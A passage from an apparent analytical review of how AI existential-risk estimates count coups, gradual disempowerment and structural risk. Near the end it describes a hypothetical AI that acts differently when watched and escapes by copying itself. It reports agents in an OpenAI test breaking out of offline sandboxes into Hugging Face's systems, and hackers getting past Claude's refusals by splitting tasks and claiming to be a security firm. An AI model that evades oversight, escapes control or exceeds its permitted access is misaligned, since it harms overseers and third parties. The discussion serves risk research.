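Davidson puts the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, a figure he calls "very made up" in the AXRP interview. He gives about the same figure for AI takeover. To justify the 10%, he supposes that most of the conditions are likely to hold but that two steps have about a 40% chance each: somebody powerful decides to do something really egregious, and the plan then works. Multiplying the two gives 16%, and Davidson says the figure should perhaps be higher, since a president and a company could each attempt a coup.

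He gives a time horizon in another 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, where he puts the risk for the United States at around 10% over 30 years. He says that existing political trends would give about 2% without AI, which is the comparison needed to apply the "not without AI" test. If AI doesn't prevent any of the coups that would have happened anyway, it accounts for about eight of the ten percentage points.

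He expects the danger to change during those 30 years. Once AI runs much of the economy, the government and the army, the danger will depend largely on what people have already decided those systems should refuse to do. If the systems reliably refuse to help with a coup, democracy could be safer than it is now. So it would be a mistake to turn the 10% into an annual rate and extend it for centuries.

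It would also be a mistake to add the 10% directly to a probability of existential catastrophe. A coup in one country is not necessarily the end of humanity's prospects, and at least two more conditions have to hold:

P(existential catastrophe from a coup) = P(coup) × P(lasting control of the world, given a coup) × P(most of the future's value is lost, given that control).

A 10% chance of a coup adds 2.5 percentage points if each of the last two factors is 50%, and 6.4 if each is 80%. Davidson's reasons for taking the middle factor seriously apply mainly to the United States. As long as power there is divided, he expects some groups to defend trade and alliances, and rival companies to sell AI abroad at competitive prices. A dictator could force the companies to charge other countries whatever he liked, and could use the American lead in AI to dominate those countries.

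Davidson thinks that countries which are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, run a very large risk of this kind of coup, because their leaders have less left to do. Where the country is weak, though, its dictator may never have much influence on the rest of the world. That would be terrible for the people who live there and might still count for almost nothing in an estimate of existential risk. (China is different. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Davidson describes a future in which Xi Jinping uses AI to make his control permanent while the United States stays democratic, and he regards this as a permanent loss for the world.)

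Coups and AI takeovers also overlap. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 19%. But they are probably not independent. A commenter on a post about *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who attempts such a coup makes it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because the plotter has to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. If half of all coups ended in an AI takeover, the combined figure would fall to 15%. Adding Davidson's two 10% estimates therefore overstates his P(doom), even before allowing for coups that are not existential catastrophes.

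A handful of people could also end up in charge without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, another author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, describes a case in which elections continue and voters support whichever candidate offers them the best material benefits, because everyone is getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people read and believe. It is hard to identify a moment when anyone acted illegitimately, so an estimate that includes only illegal seizures of power would leave this case out. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) treats it as part of the same problem as coups.

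### Reasons to leave human misuse out

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe doesn't require deciding who is to blame, so misuse can be counted even though the fault lies with a person. There is good reason not to blame the AI system, since people have always wanted weapons and power, and nobody would say that radio caused the coups that began at a radio station. For deciding what to count, it is more useful to apply Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of how far the danger would fall if one agent behaved better. It would fall a long way if only one person in the world wanted to misuse AI. But if Davidson is right that many people want more power and that AI development will put a few of them in a position to take it, persuading one of them to behave better won't help much.

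Another reason is that the remedies are political. Courts and legislatures stop presidents from becoming dictators, and an alignment researcher may have little to contribute. This is partly true. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority may remove safeguards set up by others once these become inconvenient. Technical safeguards are therefore of little use against people who can switch them off.

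Even so, many of the remedies are the same. Davidson thinks that testing models, protecting whistleblowers, making companies more open and monitoring how people use large amounts of computing power would help against both coups and misalignment. He also suggests that two companies could check each other's models for secret loyalties, or that one company's model could control a military robot while the other's could shut it down. These measures would help against a model with hidden aims, whether a person put the aims there or they arose by accident. The remedies conflict mainly on whether to combine AI development in one national project, which would be dangerous if the wrong people ran it. Amodei's essay similarly calls for government action as well as technical work, such as training models on written principles and studying their internal workings. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario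 Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends the essay more for these remedies than for its warnings.

One proposed remedy, Davidson's idea that AI systems should obey the law and not any one person, raises a difficult political problem. Filan replied that the United States exists because some British colonies broke the law, and asked what an automated army should do if California declared independence illegally and most Americans supported it. Davidson agreed that this was a real problem. Whoever automates the army will have to build in some answer, perhaps without noticing, and the wrong one could make bad laws as hard to escape as a dictator.

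The strongest objection is that dictatorships end. Dictators die, their generals turn on them, or foreign armies remove them. A tyranny that lasts forty years is a disaster, but it leaves the rest of the future intact. Davidson replies that today's dictators have to share power with the people they depend on, who can revolt. A ruler with robot soldiers and AI officials would not have this problem. He would still die eventually, unless technology changed that too, but he could order the systems to obey an heir. Foreign rivals might prefer to make a deal with him, and they could not remove him if he ruled the world.

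But that reply assumes extremely capable AI. Davidson says weaker systems could make surveillance and censorship much easier and so speed up the decline of a democracy, but they would not let one person replace everyone whose cooperation he needs. If a small group seized power with today's drones, the existing army might take it back. A forecaster who doubts that AI will ever replace soldiers and officials should therefore expect AI-enabled dictatorships to end much as earlier ones did, and can reasonably leave most of them out of an estimate of existential catastrophe.

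### Is human takeover better than AI takeover?

A permanent human dictatorship might be less bad than an AI takeover, because the dictator would presumably like some of the things that other humans like. If it would be much less bad, there is a case for counting only the AI takeover as an existential catastrophe.

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, tentatively argues the opposite. He observes that today's AI systems are more patient, honest and unselfish than most people, and thinks this follows from how they learn. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in humans when these were advantageous, and people still often benefit from behaving badly. Developers can watch an AI system in training far more closely than people are watched, and they try to reward only good behaviour.

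The comparison should be between the humans who would seize power and the AI systems that would, because an average AI system might never take over. Davidson first presents a version of the argument that favours humans. He expects AI systems to have better values than humans on average, but he is much less certain about them, so the worst systems could be very bad.

As an invented example, suppose we score values so that higher is better, and scores are normally distributed. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. Anyone who scores below −2 will seize power if they can. About 2% of humans fall below that line, with an average score of about −2.4, compared with about 16% of AI systems, with an average of about −3.6. The AI systems that would seize power therefore have worse values on average than the humans who would, even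 though AI systems have better values overall.

Davidson then argues that the line is in the wrong place. Whether a system seizes power depends less on how good its goals are than on whether it respects the law and lets people correct it. A system whose goals were good for everyone could still take over to achieve them. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it decent values.

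He also thinks that people who would seize the world for themselves are much more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and that a human ruler may be sadistic or vengeful in ways that an AI system probably wouldn't be. But a dictator who already has everything has less reason to mistreat people, so he might behave better once he was secure. Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. He expects an AI system that could take over to be clever enough to avoid hugely damaging mistakes, whereas a human dictator might ignore good advice. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he adds that the number of rulers matters a lot. Ten people would bring a wider range of moral views than one and would have to compromise, though he still considers rule by ten people very bad.

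The weakest part of the argument, as Davidson acknowledges, is the step from today's polite chatbots to the systems that might take over. Future systems may get most of their training from automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward success rather than kindness. A system trained that way might care a great deal about finishing projects and using resources well, and might fill the future with things that have no value to people. Davidson still expects it to produce a lot of value by human standards, because developers would also give it some training in good behaviour. But he published the piece as a rough research note, with less confidence than usual in its conclusions.

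In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalls that several people on the forum had considered the question before and concluded the opposite, that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The commenter also complains that readers were treating "might be worse" as if it meant "will be worse in expectation". The complaint is fair about the title, but Davidson does say in the note that he leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad.

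Counting human takeovers is justified if a permanent dictatorship would waste most of what the future could contain, even if an AI takeover would waste more. But if Davidson's more optimistic claims about AI are right, narrow estimates are too high. Carlsmith gave a 95% probability that permanent loss of human power to AI would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who expects the AI systems to use that power fairly well should choose a lower number. At 50%, with Carlsmith's other premises unchanged, his overall estimate falls from 5% to under 3%.

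## Counting the gradual loss of human influence

Humanity could also lose control of the world without anybody seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible future in which companies, governments and ordinary people give AI one job after another because it does each job better or more cheaply. No AI system plots against people and no dictator stages a coup, but humans end up with so little part in running the world that they can't change its direction, and perhaps can't even feed themselves. The paper calls this an existential catastrophe. Narrow estimates leave it out, and so do broad estimates that add only weapons and coups.

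### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests fairly well today, though far from perfectly. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. These systems also depend on human work, so they break down if too many people are hungry, uneducated or unwilling to cooperate. The second reason is easy to miss because no country has ever been able to do without its people.

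Companies need workers, and the wages they pay give people money to spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers have received around 60% of GDP for more than a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder ones. If AI can do almost all thinking work, there may be no harder tasks left for people to do. Wages would then fall, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

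Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company whose managers check every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide. People who expect AI to take over a profession won't spend years training for it, which makes the AI more necessary. Workers might not be safe even while wages are rising. In their simplified model, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse before it has taken over the last.

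Culture depends on people because ideas need people to hold and spread them. An ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them, which loosely limits how harmful an idea can become. If AI systems write most of what people read, choose who sees it and increasingly talk to one another, an idea could spread because it suits the AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers wrote about them, and these texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting were then enough to make another company's model behave like Sydney. However, people did most of the spreading because Sydney fascinated them, which weakens the example.

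The state needs citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments have extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or similar sources, need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies and used AI for policing and defence would be in a similar position, and it would have no human soldiers who might refuse an order. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) describes similar but milder damage, in which AI makes official decisions harder to follow and institutions less able to understand and respond to the public.

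The argument about states has the best evidence, because rentier states already exist. The outcome doesn't seem inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs Norwegians to staff its police and army.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence these systems have on one another can do harm as easily as good. Governments can regulate companies, and public opinion can restrain governments, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both government policy and public attitudes.

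Kulveit and colleagues also think that repairing one system can weaken another. Suppose AI puts most people out of work, and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. That solves the immediate economic problem, but citizens now depend on the government for their living, while the government no longer depends on them for its revenue. If it also protects people from manipulative AI-made media, it gains power over what they read. A country that limits AI to avoid these problems may fall behind countries that don't, so the researchers regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. They still think people can intervene, and they suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and faster, more representative forms of democracy, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

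How far the process goes depends on the strength of the feedback, and Kulveit and colleagues don't try to measure this. As a simple illustration, suppose that each unit of influence people lose in one round causes them to lose a further *r* units in the next. An initial loss of 1 then leads to a total loss of

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r), if r is less than 1.

If r is 0.5, the total is 2, and if r is 0.9, it is 10. If r is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. Two readers who accept every mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe could therefore still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about the size of r. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but don't give a probability.

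### Slow collapse and the machine economy

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk involves an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a superintelligence taking over. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms, which weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. These harms include manipulation, misinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. Researchers usually classify them as ethical or social risks rather than existential ones. Hinton, for instance, has contrasted his own worries with those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues that enough of the harms Gebru worries about could add up to an existential catastrophe.

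Suppose a society faces one serious shock a year and has a 0.1% chance of collapsing each time. Over 50 years, its chance of collapse is about 5%. If AI weakens the society and raises the yearly chance to 1%, the 50-year chance rises to about 40%. The final shock might be a drought or a banking crisis unrelated to AI, so a forecaster who looks only at the last cause would not count the collapse as an AI catastrophe. The "not without AI" test would count most of these collapses, because most would not have happened if AI had not weakened the society.

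*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies both accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment as an unintentional loss of control that involves many agents. But accumulative risk, as Kasirzadeh describes it, ends with society falling apart, while the economy may grow faster than ever under the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Kasirzadeh also includes deliberate harm, such as cyberattacks, so a forecaster who has already counted misuse would count some harm twice by adding accumulative risk to the total.

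In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that Cappelen and colleagues' model of the four ways humanity might survive leaves out some routes to catastrophe. In one of the four, powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying people. The systems could have such goals even as people handed over their economy and government to them. A forecaster using the model would then record a success, even though people might have lost the ability to direct their own lives, which Cappelen and colleagues count as destruction.

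Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has co-written two taxonomies that include a gradual loss of control. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell classified risks to society according to whether anybody intended harm. One of their categories is a gradual handover of control driven by competition, and Kulveit and colleagues quote it as a match for their own scenario. Companies automate to work faster, and they prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals are faster. Eventually the companies form what Critch and Russell call a "production web", which no longer needs people as workers or customers. The companies then have no commercial reason to avoid harming people.

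*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only futures in which all or almost all humans are killed. It first separates killings that someone intended from those that no one did. It then sorts the intended killings by whether the intention belonged to a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or an AI system. If several of these apply, the first on that list determines the category, so a massacre that a government and its AI systems both intended is classified under states. The AI category therefore contains only killings that AI systems intended and no state, institution or individual did, and its probability would be lower than that of all killings that AI systems intend.

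Critch and Tsimerman's example of killing without intent is a gradual disempowerment that ends in mass death. In it, robots become people's friends and colleagues, gain legal rights and come to outnumber human voters. Landowners find solar panels more profitable than crops. The robots kill the people who protest violently, and most of the others starve. Critch has said he sees an additional 50% chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control, but neither that figure nor the taxonomy covers outcomes in which people are alive but powerless. The taxonomy also leaves out extinction through falling birth rates, partly because killings are more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent.

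### Would aligned AI warn its users?

A critic could accept that gradual disempowerment is possible but deny that a risk estimate needs to count it separately. An AI system aligned with its user's interests would warn him if he were losing influence, and millions of such systems could help their users organise. If so, people would be gradually disempowered only if their AI systems were misaligned, and a narrow estimate would already include the risk.

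Kulveit and colleagues answer that each system can do what its instructions require while society as a whole moves away from what people want. An invented example shows how this could happen even with excellent advice. Suppose 100 business owners are each deciding whether to replace their staff with AI. An owner who does so gains 10, but the resulting loss of human influence does 30 worth of harm to the group, shared equally among all 100. An honest and loyal AI adviser would have to tell each owner that automating will leave her 9.7 better off, whatever the others do. If they all automate, each gains 10 and loses 30, ending up 20 worse off than if none had. The adviser can warn each owner about this, but automating is still her best individual choice.

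The advisers could also recommend a law that binds everybody and help negotiate it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, along with better tools for forecasting and bargaining. Aligned AI would therefore probably reduce the risk, but how much would depend on whom the most powerful systems served. A system that faithfully serves a company's shareholders may have no reason to warn the workers it replaces, and AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some kinds of regulation.

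The critic might say that such a system isn't truly aligned, because an aligned system would serve humanity as a whole. But that standard is much more demanding than the one behind most narrow estimates. Carlsmith's 5%, for example, concerned systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Someone who classifies gradual disempowerment as misalignment by the critic's standard has to add it to her estimate of misalignment. If she removes it from the structural category but keeps a narrow figure for misalignment, she doesn't count it at all.

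### Is this ordinary social change?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, because developers have to turn better AI methods into useful applications, and people and organisations then have to adopt them. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations even when AI is much more advanced than it is now, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI.

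*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* compares AI to electricity and predicts that it will have profound effects. Calling AI "normal" doesn't imply that it is harmless or predictable. The guide's main claim is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so society has many opportunities to intervene. Adoption can also be extremely slow. Air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of failing to modernise it are plain.

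Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power matter far more than the catastrophes usually discussed as existential risks. They consider these harms roughly similar to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks but unlikely to be existential. The Industrial Revolution also brought harsh working conditions and exploitation, and people responded with new political movements.

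*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions that comparison. When machines replaced muscle power, people could still make a living by thinking, but it is unclear how they will make a living if machines replace brain power too. *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies. Both objections fit Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Evidence that companies are slow to adopt AI is therefore a good reason to expect disempowerment to come later rather than sooner, but a weaker reason to think it won't happen.

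Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument is that people will stay in control as adoption proceeds. They expect supervising AI to become a larger part of human work. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect companies to drop human supervisors because they cost money and slow work down, and because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. Researchers could test these predictions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

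The two sides also consider different periods. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what will come after the world they describe, and they compare planning that far ahead to predicting electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Somebody who agrees with them can reasonably give gradual disempowerment a low probability over the next few decades, but their argument doesn't support either a low or a high probability over the next two centuries.

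Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects people to resist. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies that slide into disaster without serious opposition, with feedback that speeds the decline but none that slows it. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People also act on their expectations. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs might organise against it long before it can do those jobs. In the simple model above, their resistance would lower r.

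Jedlička is right that neither account pays much attention to mass movements against AI. But he goes too far when he says that Kulveit and colleagues ignore feedback that could slow the process. They discuss regulation, redistribution and protest, and explain why they expect each to become less effective. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", before such AI exists. A forecaster who agrees with him should lower the probability of a smooth decline and raise the probability of serious conflict.

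### Comfortable but powerless

Gradual disempowerment may also not be bad enough to count as a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues use the term absolute disempowerment for a future in which people struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because machines have outbid them for land and energy. Few people would object to calling that a catastrophe. Under what they call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than ever but have little say over the economy, culture or government. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to produce remarkable work while their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such a future for human culture is "not obviously bad in and of itself". They still think a world economy that people could no longer direct would be an enormous loss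 of human potential, even if living standards never fell.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a gradual loss of human influence if the loss is permanent and drastic. The 2013 version that Kasirzadeh quotes applies to all intelligent life that originated on Earth, not only to humans. Kulveit and colleagues point out that Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks already included a slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values. Bostrom added that near-term choices could determine whether this erosion happened, even if it took a very long time.

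Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk, argues that a P(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90–98% probability of existential catastrophe. Suppose superintelligent AI leaves humanity the Solar System and takes the roughly four billion other galaxies within reach. People might live very well, and many would not call this doom, but it would still count as an existential catastrophe because humanity would have lost almost everything it could have had. On this reading, the extra 70 to 78 percentage points come from futures in which humanity survives but gets only a tiny share of what was possible.

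Some commenters on Nesov's argument reject this use of the term. One pointed out that when people call a war "existential" for a country, they mean it could destroy the country, not that it could limit its growth. On this view, most people already use "existential risk" this way, whatever Bostrom intended. People also tend to judge the future against what they have now, so it seems absurd to put the loss of galaxies that nobody owns in the same category as everyone's violent death. A defender of Bostrom's usage replied that this is a reason to keep it, because people who give no thought to the far future may be making decisions that ruin it.

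Another commenter would keep the category but narrow it. Because a future that achieved 1% of humanity's potential might still be extraordinarily good, this commenter usually counts only losses of more than about 99.999%. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies, a future with 40,000 of the four billion would fall just outside the category, but Nesov's future with only the Solar System would still be a catastrophe. The commenter also proposed an absolute threshold, under which the future counts as a catastrophe if its total value is no more than 1,000 times that of the happiest billion lives in 2024. Ten billion equally happy people, replaced by a new generation every 80 years, would exceed that threshold after about 8,000 years, so a long and happy future in the Solar System would not count as a catastrophe.

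### How bad is extinction?

Greaves suggests counting an event as an existential catastrophe if it would be at least roughly as bad as premature extinction. Whether a loss of human influence qualifies then depends on why extinction would be bad. If it would be bad mainly because it would prevent a vast number of good future lives, then confining humanity to one small corner of the universe could be nearly as bad. If the main reason is the harm to the people who die, a comfortable life without power is nowhere near as bad. Greaves notes that some theories of population ethics may not treat premature extinction as enormously bad, in which case the definition would need a different benchmark. *Democratising Risk* similarly links the broad usage to a particular moral outlook, in which a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value and failing to achieve it would be an existential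 catastrophe.

She also argues that the survival of the human species isn't what matters most. If other intelligent, sentient beings, even AI systems, replaced us and lived good lives, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. A definition based on human extinction can therefore include some futures that Bostrom's definition leaves out, and vice versa.

| Future | Human extinction only | Bostrom's definition |
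|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill everyone and create nothing of value | Included | Included |
| A machine economy leaves a few survivors in permanent poverty | Left out | Included |
| People live well in the Solar System, while AI systems waste the rest | Left out | Included |
| People are rich but permanently unable to direct the economy or the state | Left out | Included if the lost potential is large enough |
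| Humanity dies out peacefully and sentient AI systems flourish | Included | Probably left out |

It is also hard to say when a gradual catastrophe happens. Ord, as Kasirzadeh quotes him, takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. That would seem to exclude a slow decline, however badly it ended. Greaves considers defining a catastrophe by how much of the future's value an event actually destroys, but then nobody can be sure at the time that one has happened, because even a dictatorship that looks permanent might fall. She also considers using the loss of expected value, which people can estimate at the time. But if each year's decisions removed 3% of the future's remaining expected value, only about 5% would be left after a century, although no single year's loss would look like an existential catastrophe. A forecaster could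 avoid this problem by estimating the probability that humans will have permanently lost most of their influence by 2100, instead of the probability that a catastrophe will happen by then.

An AI takeover is easier to date than a gradual loss of influence, and at least one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated how often it would lead to human extinction. He thinks it would do so about 25% of the time. Someone who accepts that figure and gives takeover a 20% chance should put the risk of extinction through takeover at 5%. Whether the other 15 percentage points belong in her P(doom) depends on what she means by doom. If Carlsmith had counted only extinction, Greenblatt's figure would reduce his 5% to a little over 1%.

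People who expect humanity to survive a takeover argue that a civilisation with billions of galaxies would lose almost nothing by sparing the Solar System, and that AI trained on human writing might keep some concern for humans. Others reply that humans have driven many species to extinction and bred others for their own use, so AI with human-like values might treat us no better.

Forecasters should not apply Greenblatt's 25% to gradual disempowerment without further argument. AI systems that already run everything have less reason to kill people to gain control, but there may also be little reason to feed people who no longer produce anything. A forecaster who includes gradual disempowerment therefore needs a separate estimate of how often it kills people. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly gives separate probabilities that most people die and that humanity ruins its future.

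## The case that the categories do not separate

A forecaster who gives separate probabilities for AI takeover, coups and a gradual loss of influence has to decide where each catastrophe belongs, which can be difficult. Suppose a competitor is about to release a new AI system, so a company releases a similar one that its own staff distrust, and the company's system escapes human control. The system had aims that nobody meant to give it, the company was careless, and competition made the carelessness profitable. Krueger argued in 2023 that most existential risk from AI is structural in this way, and that dividing it into accidents and misuse hides the cause.

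### Negligence and the word "accident"

Krueger compares the problem to climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless governments regulate it, as with any technology that can do a lot of harm to outsiders. Calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable, when the people responsible should have known better and some of them almost certainly did, while calling it misuse suggests that someone intended the harm. Neither word fits a team that talks itself into cutting corners, which Krueger says happens even in Yudkowsky's stories of doom.

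Many of the replies were about the word "accident". John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, said he associates it with a painfully obvious risk that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah, whose DeepMind paper came out two years later, said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was the word that excuses people, because it implies that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still thought that "structural" often describes reality better. He worried that people who hear about accidents will think developers just need to be more careful, although their incentives push them to be less careful.

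Another commenter pointed out that road-safety specialists are giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Byrnes answered that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and still blamed plenty of people. Someone else proposed "recklessness", but Bensinger thought researchers who don't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning wasn't meant for them.

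People clearly use the word in both ways, so Krueger is right that it can mislead. But his complaint affects a narrow estimate less than one might expect. A system with unintended aims is misaligned whether its developers were careful or grossly negligent, so an estimate of the risk from misaligned AI should already include the catastrophes that negligence makes possible. Accepting Krueger's argument may change how someone explains the risk, and perhaps how likely they think companies are to act safely, without removing any catastrophe from the estimate.

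### Can most of the risk be structural?

Krueger wrote that the "large majority" of existential risk from AI is structural, but the primer he recommended on the term, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, gives a reason not to make such claims. In it, Clarke and Whittlestone follow Zwetsloot and Dafoe in treating structure as a perspective that people can take on any risk. For example, we can ask what incentives made a coup or an escaped AI system more likely. If every risk has a structural side, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the total is structural. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking instead how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much that risk would fall if people had different incentives.

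The answers to this last question don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 10%. Seven percentage points come from catastrophes that require both a misaligned system and a race that pushes its developer to release it early. Another two points come from catastrophes that require only the misaligned system, and the last point from those that require only the race. Solving alignment would remove nine points, and ending the race would remove eight. One person could therefore say that 90% of the risk depends on misalignment and another that 80% depends on competition, and both would be right.

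Not every case is mixed. Clarke and Whittlestone mention stories much like gradual disempowerment, in which nobody is malicious or incompetent. Byrnes gives the example of a war in which both sides have AI systems that do what their designers want, and humanity dies in the crossfire. Neither side has to be malicious. These cases are as purely structural as a catastrophe can be, but they are a much smaller group than the one Krueger has in mind.

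Clarke and Whittlestone said that the Uber crash could be "well-described" as an accident, though it also had structural causes. A commenter objected that the engineers had decided to put looking good ahead of safety. Clarke agreed, and added that the whole vocabulary now seemed mostly unnecessary to him. He wrote that when something goes wrong, the cause can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of all three. People could label each event by its main cause, but it is unclear what would make a cause the main one.

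A suggestion in the same discussion draws on the law, which classifies harm by whether the person intended it, knew it would follow, knew it might follow, should have foreseen it or couldn't have foreseen it. These distinctions fit Krueger's negligent companies much better than "accident" and "misuse" do. But they are about people's states of mind, so they don't cover how strong the competition was or what aims the AI system had.

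### One escape, three rules

A forecaster could still choose a classification rule and apply it strictly. Suppose a laboratory has nearly finished a system that can do most of its research. Its testers report that the system behaves differently when it can tell they are watching, and they want six months to find out why. A competitor is two months behind, so the head of the laboratory releases the system anyway. It copies itself to computers the laboratory doesn't control, and no one ever manages to shut it down.

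If intention decides the category, this catastrophe wasn't misuse, because nobody wanted it to happen. Under Bensinger's rule, it wouldn't be misuse even if the head of the laboratory had been hoping to become a dictator. But nobody wants a structural catastrophe either, so we can't tell from intention alone whether this one was structural or caused by misalignment.

Sorted by nearest cause, the escape counts as misalignment, because the AI system took the last step before the loss of control. But small changes to the story can change the classification. If the escaped system pays a technician to make a virus, and he knows what it is for, the last step is a human crime. The catastrophe then counts as misuse, though the danger began in the same laboratory with the same system.

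Sorting by the most preventable cause comes closest to what a government would want to know, but identifying that cause depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the competitor would have released an equally dangerous system two months later, the laboratory would have achieved little by waiting, and only a rule that bound both companies would have helped, which makes the catastrophe structural. If the competitor was years behind, one person could have prevented the catastrophe by being patient, and calling it structural seems to greatly understate his responsibility. An alignment researcher might disagree with both descriptions, because a reliable way to correct the system in a week would have made the delay unnecessary.

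*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents taken from news reports, gives each incident exactly one of eight causal tags. The tags record whether a human or an AI system caused the incident, whether this was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The invented escape would be hard to tag, because the system intended it and the laboratory didn't. The tags also don't record competition, so counting them could never show how much of the harm was structural.

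### Two attacks by AI agents

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its model, Claude, for espionage. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group attacked about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

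If intention decides the category, the campaign was misuse, because people wanted the harm and used AI to cause it. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the hackers got round the training by dividing the attacks into tasks that looked innocent and telling Claude that it worked for a security firm and was testing defences. Claude therefore did what its users wanted and what its developer had tried to prevent. Whether to call it aligned depends on whose goals it is supposed to share, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the alignment target. The target might be the designers, the users or all of humanity. If misalignment requires aims that neither developers nor users intended, the campaign was misuse and not misalignment, even though Claude carried out most of the steps.

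The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is harder to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software in environments that were supposed to have no internet access. AI agents running on the models got around these restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed". People had asked the agents to break into a test target, but not another company.

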